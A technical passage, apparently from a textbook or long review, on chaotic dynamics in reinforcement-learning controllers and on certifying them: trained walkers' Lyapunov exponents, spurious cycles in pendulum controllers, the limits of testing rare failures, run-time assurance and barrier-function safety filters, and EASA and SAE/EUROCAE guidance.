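|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 88% | 100% | Failed |
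| 0.05 | under 0.001% | 99.5% | Succeeded |
| 0.5 | 0% | 61% | Succeeded |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | Failed |

The ripple and hill are invented, but they show why too little or too much noise can prevent learning. The researchers ran each noise width with five random seeds.

Averaging also flattens narrow peaks that training needs to find. A planar quadrotor, a simplified drone with two propellers, flips over unless both produce the same thrust, so the best controller sits on a narrow spike in the return. With two commands, averaging over noise of width 0.1 lowers a bell-shaped spike of width 0.01 to about a hundredth of its height. When Wang and colleagues started training from the best quadrotor controller, the return fell after a single round and never recovered. The quadrotor isn't chaotic, so jagged returns aren't the only obstacle to training.

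A finished controller normally runs without noise, so the noise has to shrink during training. Shrinking it amounts to running the heat equation backwards, which magnifies small errors, much as sharpening a blurred photograph magnifies its grain. The hopper avoided the worst of this because, after 100 rounds, its controller kept the motion stable and the return around the trained weights was smooth even without noise. Random commands had helped training leave the chaotic region.

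### Learning the spread of possible returns

Another approach, distributional reinforcement learning, trains the network to estimate how likely each possible future return of a command is. Deep Q-Network, the method behind the simulated vehicle that hit its obstacle, estimates only the average return. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, argue that the distributional approach makes training steadier in chaotic systems.

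They compare distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. One step from two different starting states gives two distributions, and K is the largest possible ratio of the Wasserstein distance between those distributions to the distance between the starting states. They prove that if γK < 1, the distribution of returns changes with the starting state at a bounded rate.

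This condition is harder to meet than Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that it fails for a noise-free chaotic system, but expect the noise in practical systems to make K small. However, noise that is simply added to the next state leaves the average next state unchanged, and the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never less than the distance between their averages. K is therefore at least as large as the stretching without noise. They also point out that a smoothly changing distribution has a smoothly changing average, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the distributional method is better, and the case for it rests mainly on the experiments.

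The experiments used four simple systems. Two are chaotic maps, where the controller can remove the chaos by bringing the state to an unstable resting point and holding it there. In the other two, a weak swimmer has to use swirling currents to reach a goal and can't stop the chaos. The distributional method, QRDQN, had smaller and smoother training errors than Deep Q-Network. Its returns were only slightly or inconsistently better on the maps, and more clearly better in the currents.

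Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method, needed about a fifth as much training as either of the other two methods and achieved the best return on every system except one of the maps. Rudd-Jones and colleagues credit the smoothing effect of its random commands. That explanation fits the 2024 analysis, but PPO differs from the other methods in many ways, and the experiments didn't vary its randomness. The experiments also used a finite list of commands, to which the bell-curve argument doesn't directly apply. The hopper tests are better evidence because they compared different amounts of noise within one method.

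### Trained walkers and tiny disturbances

Training can succeed and still leave the closed loop chaotic. Control engineers usually want stability, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) defines as runs that start near a target state staying near it or converging to it. A high return doesn't require this stability, so a walker can earn a high reward for its speed and posture while its legs follow a different sequence of positions in every run.

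Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the Lyapunov exponents of controllers trained with the algorithms SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated tasks, including moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run. They trained three controllers for each task and algorithm, and followed disturbances of size 0.0001 for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states.

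With no commands, the largest exponent was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 made it negative in the three simplest tasks, so nearby runs converged. Dreamer V3 made those tasks slightly chaotic. All three algorithms produced chaos in the three walker tasks and in a running task with a simulated cheetah.

In one example, changing the initial angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs differ visibly after about 50 steps. Some of these runs earned much less reward than others, even though the controller performed well on average.

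To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault changed Dreamer V3, which trains its controller on futures predicted by a learned model. Their version predicts three futures from the same state and penalizes the variance between them. The highest possible reward in each task is 1,000.

| Task | Exponent, original | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, original | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
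| Cart-pole, balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The penalty removed the chaos only for the point mass. In the walking task, a small gap doubled every 4.3 steps without the penalty and every 4.9 steps with it. All the original exponents are above 0.01, the threshold for Young and Pugeault's discount factor of 0.99, so the 2023 theorem doesn't guarantee that the return is smooth around these trained controllers.

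They also tested six of the tasks with random noise added to every measurement. The penalty raised the reward in four of them and made little difference in the standing and cheetah tasks. A lower exponent did not reliably predict this benefit. In the standing task the exponent fell by more than half but the reward under noise hardly changed, while in the swing-up task the exponent rose and the reward under noise improved.

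### Rewarding the whole motion

A later paper by the same researchers offers an explanation for the chaos. The standard reward for walking depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so training has no reason to control the rest of the body. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, therefore give trained controllers a second round of training with a different reward. They run the controller from 128 starting states and keep the run with the highest reward as a reference. At each step, they find the point on the reference run closest to the robot's current measurements and take the next point as the target. If the robot's next measurements are at distance d from the target, the reward is

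1/(1 + (17/3)·d²)

It is 1 at the target, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. Because d includes every measurement, the controller must now keep the whole body close to the reference run.

This worked well for controllers trained with SAC. In three walker and three humanoid tasks, the exponents fell by factors of 8 to 56. For the walking humanoid, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.0034, so a small gap doubled every 204 steps instead of every 3.6. Rewards stayed about the same or rose, probably because the humanoid fell less often.

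The results for PPO don't support the paper's claim of a roughly tenfold reduction for both algorithms. In the walker's walking task, the exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053 and the reward fell from 961 to 904. The PPO humanoids never learned their tasks, scoring at most 84 out of 1,000 before the second round and 13 after it, so their low exponents aren't evidence of stable walking. The reported rewards are also interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, so rare falls would hardly show up in them.

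Young and Pugeault warn that the method may fail if the robot starts far from the states in the reference run, or if the measurements leave out part of the state.

Learned feedback can also make a disordered system more regular. In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025), a controller merged the two preferred states of the turbulent flow behind a blunt object into a single attractor. Replaying the same commands without feedback brought the two states back and made the drag reduction and energy savings much smaller.

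### Cycles that never reach the target

A controller can also fail in a regular way. A pendulum that should balance upright may instead swing forever in the same cycle. A high average return can hide this if most starting states lead to the target. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) searched for such behaviour in simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole. They compared deep networks with small networks and with symbolic controllers, which are short, readable formulas. They derived the simpler controllers from a deep network, except for one published formula, and then tuned the formulas further.

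An evolutionary search looked for starting states with especially poor returns. A simulator rounds its numbers, so a cycle it produces could be a numerical artefact. Cyranka and colleagues therefore used interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number. They wrote the cycle as a set of equations and built a correction rule that leaves only an exact solution unchanged. If, for example, the rule moves the approximate cycle by at most 0.001 and at least halves the distance between any two nearby candidates, then an exact cycle exists within 0.001/(1 − 0.5) = 0.002 of the approximate one.

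For the pendulum, a perfect return is 0. The second column of figures comes from a simulator that uses the same time step but a different numerical method. The last column covers 1,000 steps, and the others cover 200.

| Controller | Average return, original simulator | Average return, other method | Worst run found, original simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 | −927 |
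| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −874 |
| Two formulas from the study | −165 and −207 | −659 and −604 | −9,870 |

The published formula did as well as the deep network in the original simulator, where all 100 plotted runs ended upright. With the other numerical method, some runs settled into a cycle instead. Cyranka and colleagues proved that such cycles exist, and that they also exist with the original method if the time step is 5 to 50 times shorter. Shorter steps simulate a real pendulum more accurately, so the formula probably did well because the original step was coarse.

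The figure of −9,870 is 1,000 times −π², the score of a pendulum that hangs straight down without moving. Both formulas command zero torque in that state, but near it they push in the direction of the swing, so a small nudge would set the pendulum moving. A cycle that attracts nearby states is a more serious fault because the pendulum returns to it after a nudge.

The search found no stable cycles for the deep network on the pendulum. On the cart-pole, Cyranka and colleagues proved that the deep network has cycles, but these are small wobbles near the target. When they halved the time step, the search found worse failures, with very large penalties. The penalty included the speed of the cart and the pole.

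They conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust, contrary to the common preference for simple formulas in critical applications. The evidence is limited. It covers two small tasks, and the simpler controllers may have done worse partly because they were imperfect copies of the deep network. Failing to find a cycle doesn't prove there is none, and the interval limits became too wide to prove how bad the deep network's worst cart-pole runs were.

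### From simulation to hardware

None of the exponents or cycles come from a physical robot. Young and Pugeault argue that chaos is one reason learned controllers remain rare outside simulation, but they didn't test this on hardware. A real robot has friction, flexible joints and delays that a simulator only approximates, and these could make the exponent larger or smaller.

A positive exponent also doesn't mean that a robot will fall. Dreamer V3's walker had an exponent of 0.16, so its path was unpredictable, but it walked mostly well and scored 949 out of 1,000. On hardware, sensor errors would disturb it at every step, and nobody could predict where its feet would be a few seconds later. This may be acceptable in an empty field but not beside people or on a narrow ledge, where the exact path matters.

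The unwanted cycles are more likely to carry over to a real machine if they attract nearby states, because a strongly attracting cycle usually survives small changes in the equations. A cycle that exists only at a particular time step may disappear on a real machine, and new cycles may appear. Changing the simulator's numerical method and time step is an easy first test, and the published pendulum formula would have failed it. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a real machine also differs from the simulator in ways these changes don't reproduce.

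## Switching to a backup controller and certifying the whole

A controller can pass every simulated test and still fail on a real machine, partly because the tests reach only some of the states the machine will meet. Suppose that one state in a million is dangerous. A single random test misses the dangerous states with probability 0.999999, so a million independent tests miss them all with probability

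0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a controller that has passed every test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that N tests all succeed is about e^(−pN). This falls to 5% at pN = 3, so N tests without a failure rule out rates above about 3/N at 95% confidence. Showing that a controller fails at most once in a million tests therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. Regulators of large aircraft usually want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of flying.

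Faults near a boundary are especially easy to miss because they occupy thin regions. Suppose a network fails only when three measurements each fall within a particular 1% of their range. If the measurements vary evenly and independently, the network fails in only one state in a million. Making a network steeper at a jump narrows the faulty strip, so random tests find it less often.

The tests must also resemble real use. Most of Bak and Tran's batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained no collision between aircraft approaching each other vertically. A batch without such a collision is evidence that the rate is below two per million, and the rate in their simulations was about one in 20 million. These figures apply to the simulated mix of encounters. The rate would be far higher on an air route that repeatedly produced the dangerous geometry.

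Engineers need far fewer tests if they know where failures can occur. Suppose they can show that every failure lies in a strip containing one encounter in 10,000. Then 300 clean tests inside the strip limit the failure rate there to 1%, and the overall rate to one in a million. But this works only if they know where the strip is, and the location given by a learned model may be wrong.

### Handing control to a trusted controller

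Run-time assurance lets an untrusted controller operate while a monitor checks whether a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. Engineers therefore don't have to find every fault in advance.

The US Air Force's F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects pilots who lose consciousness or lose track of the ground. The untrusted controller here is the pilot, but the arrangement would be the same for a neural network. The trusted controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up at about five times the force of gravity. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.

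The safe set consists of all states from which the manoeuvre would clear the ground by a chosen margin. When the predicted path is about to enter the margin, the system takes over. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

A minimum altitude can't replace the prediction, because the height needed to recover depends on how the aircraft is flying. For example, an aircraft flying upside down at 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive loses 150 m if it takes 1.5 seconds to roll upright. If it then pulls up at about 40 m/s², after subtracting gravity, it follows a circle of radius 200²/40 = 1,000 m and loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 m before it is level. With a margin of 50 m, the system has to take over at 334 m. If the aircraft is already upright, the system can wait until 184 m, but in an upside-down 60-degree dive it has to act at about 810 m. A fixed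 limit of 810 m would prevent ordinary low flying, and a limit of 184 m would be too late for both upside-down dives.

The monitor needs only the present state, a reliable model of the recovery and a reliable map, so it doesn't have to predict what the pilot will do or how a network in the pilot's place would choose its commands.

### How early must the brakes take over?

A learned controller drives a vehicle towards a wall at 20 m/s, and the trusted controller brakes at 5 m/s². The braking distance is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m, but switching at 40 m would be too late. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to act. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² throughout this time. The vehicle then covers 8.2 m and reaches 21.2 m/s, from which it needs 44.9 m to stop. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 m, the switch has to come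 at

8.2 + 44.9 + 2 = 55.1 m

Most of this distance depends on the assumed braking. On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², the monitor has to switch at about 100 m. A monitor designed for a dry road would still switch at 55 m, and even with a perfect distance reading the vehicle would hit the wall at 14.7 m/s. The designer can always assume the wet figure, which is safe but makes the vehicle slow down unnecessarily on dry days, or measure the road's grip and trust that measurement.

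### Barrier functions

A switch leaves the network's commands alone until the last moment and then replaces them completely. A safety filter instead changes each command only as much as necessary. Many filters use a barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and permit only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. On the edge it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Of the permitted commands, the filter sends the one closest to the network's proposal.

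For a vehicle at distance d from the wall with speed v and maximum braking B, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2B), the distance left over after full braking. If a is the commanded acceleration, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/B), so the filter permits

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1)

With v = 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
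|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The vehicle has to slow down gradually instead of braking hard at the end. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. At α = 2, the vehicle may hold its speed until it is 50 m away. These limits leave out the delays and sensor errors of the previous example, which a real filter would have to account for.

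A filter can keep a system safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose a point can move in any direction and is heading for a target at (3, 0), with a round obstacle of radius 1 centred on the origin. With h = |x|² − 1, the filter forbids inward movement at the obstacle's surface. When the point reaches (−1, 0), the controller commands it to move right, but the closest command the filter permits is to stand still. The point stays there, although it would slide round the obstacle if its position were slightly different. No choice of α removes this resting point, because every continuous rule leaves one beside an obstacle.

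### A learned barrier and a missed jump

Many systems have no convenient formula for h, so engineers may train a network to represent it. The network can assign positive values to unsafe states near the edge of the safe region. If its error never exceeds e, the filter can require the learned h to stay above e. But e must be the worst error, and engineers usually measure the average error during training, which can be far smaller.

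The filter also uses the slope of h to calculate how fast h will change, and a network can approximate the value of h accurately while getting its slope badly wrong. A proof has to cover both the value and the slope, at every state on the edge of the safe set and for the real motion of the system.

Errors in the model of the motion matter just as much. At 20 m/s and h = 0, the filter commands full braking, which should hold h constant. If the brakes are 5% weaker than the model predicts, h falls by 1 m per second at first. A modest margin can cover this small error. If the vehicle drives onto ice that the model doesn't include, and braking drops from 5 to 1 m/s², h initially falls by 16 m per second. To cover a jump in braking that the model misses, the margin must be as large as the jump's full effect, so in practice the designer must either find the ice or assume it could be anywhere.

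### Where the backup can fail

In run-time assurance, the monitor's task is easier than the network's because the monitor's errors can all be on the safe side. A network optimized for the best performance has to place the boundary accurately, but a monitor can place its line well inside the safe set, with the only drawback that it interrupts the network too often. This answers the most obvious objection to run-time assurance, which is that the monitor has to find the same boundary the network couldn't learn, and that if it could do so reliably, the network might not need to learn the boundary at all.

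Switching to a backup controller works for a wall or a mountain, because engineers can measure its position. It works less well for a fold that nobody has crossed, because records from the safe side may not show where it is. The monitor then has no proven boundary to keep the system away from, and may have to rely on another learned model's estimate.

The backup must also work from the state in which it takes over. On DIII-D, the most cautious learned controller had already cut the beam power to its limit, and at TCV the shutdown could cause a disruption. In one of Bak and Tran's aircraft encounters, even an immediate turn came too late. Engineers can avoid such states only by defining the safe set as the states from which the backup works, as Auto GCAS does, and making sure the system starts inside it.

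Repeated switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable alone. Let the state be a pair of numbers (x, y). Controller A turns it into (2y, 0), and controller B turns it into (0, 2x). Either one alone brings every state to (0, 0) in two steps. But if they alternate, starting with B, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), doubling in size at every step.

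In this example, the growth cannot happen if each controller stays in charge for at least two steps. A minimum hold time also helps in many real systems, because it gives each controller time to reduce the error before the next switch. Hysteresis switching makes rapid alternation less likely by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away. The vehicle's brakes might take over at 55 m and return control only when the remaining distance is comfortably more than the network needs. A designer can also leave the backup in charge after several takeovers, since a network that keeps heading for the same edge is probably faulty.

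Finally, failures of the network and the backup may have the same cause. Suppose the network needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours and the backup fails in one rescue out of a million. If these failures are independent, an accident happens about once in a billion hours. But suppose one rescue in a hundred happens on ice, where the backup always fails. An accident then happens about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often. A monitor that uses the same faulty sensor as the network has the same weakness.

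### Early guidelines for assessing networks

In the late 1990s, Aston University and the safety assessors Lloyd's Register developed guidelines for assessing neural networks, which Nabney, Paven and colleagues describe in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*. Under the guidelines, an assessor should check both the development process and the finished network, because neither check is enough alone.

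Nabney and colleagues' treatment of the operating domain is still useful. Networks are usually less reliable when they extrapolate, but with many inputs it is hard to tell whether a new case lies inside the training data. The group therefore defined extrapolation by data density, so that a case counts as extrapolation if few training examples lie near it, even if every measurement is within its usual range. They recommended that safety-critical systems monitor how unfamiliar their inputs are during operation.

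They tried the guidelines on two projects. One was Questar, a medical product that uses recordings of brain activity to track how deeply a patient sleeps. Its developers had tested it thoroughly, but it tended to classify unfamiliar recordings as wakefulness and had no monitor to detect them. Its error bars, meant to show how uncertain each output was, were also unreliable on new data. The other was an early prototype for controlling a car engine, which used a network instead of interpolating in a sparse table of settings. The developers had trained it with squared error, which suits noise that follows a single bell curve of constant width, but had not checked whether the noise met those conditions.

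Nabney and colleagues postponed work on closed-loop networks because such networks raise questions of stability. They noted that engineers already handled imperfect models in conventional control by keeping well away from the limits that theory predicts.

In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly wanted developers to make a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence, that a network meets four criteria. The network must represent the intended function or a safe part of it, behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate inputs outside the specified set, and never produce a hazardous output. They argued that high scores on test data are not enough for critical uses, where the safety case also needs an analysis of how the network works.

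For the last criterion, they suggested output monitors or bounds. A simple bound works when some outputs are always dangerous, such as a turn too sharp for the airframe. It can't detect a collision advisory to turn the wrong way, because left and right are both permitted outputs. Whether either is dangerous depends on the state, and sometimes on what the system did a few seconds earlier, so the monitor needs a model of the encounter.

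### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed objectives in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Developers must define an operational design domain, the conditions for which they design the network. The domain includes a range for each relevant quantity and any dependence between ranges. Developers must also look for unusual combinations of values near the limits, and the system must detect inputs outside the domain.

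*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies these ideas to collision avoidance. It defines the domain of PYCASX, a system that uses networks for compression, in finer detail than earlier descriptions of the same use. A precise domain helps detect unfamiliar encounters, but not a slightly displaced switching line, because the states around that line can lie well inside the domain.

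On generalisation, EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the network may do in operation than in development. One formula that it gives for this gap is

gap < √[(D·ln(2N/D) + ln(1/δ))/N]

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and D measures how many different functions the network could represent. Suppose D = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. A million examples guarantee only that the error rate in use is within 0.23 of the rate in training. To bring the gap down to 0.001, one would need about 170 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for networks unless the amount of data is unreasonable.

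It therefore also accepts bounds from a separate test set, which don't depend on the network's size. With a million independent test cases, a standard bound puts the true error rate at most about 0.0012 above the measured one, at 95% confidence. But the error rate is an average over the domain, so all the errors may lie next to a boundary.

EASA's guidance uses the word "stability" differently from control engineering. It asks developers to check that small changes in the training data don't produce a very different network, and that sensor noise doesn't have unacceptable effects on the trained network's output. The second check has to cover the whole domain, including singular points and unusual combinations. Neither check shows that an aircraft and its controller settle down in a closed loop.

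A network for collision advisories also can't keep its output the same under every small change in its input, because the correct advisory has to switch somewhere. Developers would have to show that either advisory is safe where the switch occurs, and that noise can't make the system alternate between them. Tests alone may not show this. EASA considers formal proofs promising for checking robustness, but in 2024 it described them as limited to small regions. Closed-loop proofs are still practical only for fairly small networks.

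EASA also wants performance tests to cover all pairs of the quantities that define the domain. If there are seven quantities, each divided into ten bands, about 120 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of bands, compared with ten million tests for every full combination. But any three quantities have 1,000 combinations of bands, so these tests would miss most faults that occur only when three quantities are in particular bands at once.

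### Which rules are in force?

Issue 02 is guidance, and the rules that would follow from it are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal would apply this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation, according to *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, from the trade publication Unmanned Airspace. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework initially limits how critical a learned function may be and doesn't allow it to keep learning in operation.

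EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent during the operation. EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as proposed in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. In that paper, it also suggested that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance or unexpected behaviour after deployment.

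The American standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The earlier target was June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the American aviation authority. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

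That draft limits the first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards. It also excludes components that need an assurance level above C, on a scale where A is the strictest. Level C is for parts whose failure could have major, but not hazardous or catastrophic, consequences. This leaves networks trained by reinforcement learning, like the fusion and walking controllers, for a later issue. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for these networks by 30 June 2027.

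SAE and EUROCAE's presentation bases the safety of a learned component largely on whether it reaches set performance thresholds. Kurd and Kelly's objection to relying on test scores applies to this approach. The draft addresses the problem by limiting how critical the component may be and requiring a hazard analysis of the complete system.

Run-time assurance may fit within these limits. Aviation practice can allow a lower assurance level for one component if an independent component contains its failures. A learned controller could then be assured to level C or below, while a conventional monitor and backup meet the stricter level. The developer would have to prove that the backup can recover from every state in which it might take over, and that no common fault, such as a bad altitude reading, disables both the learned controller and the backup system.
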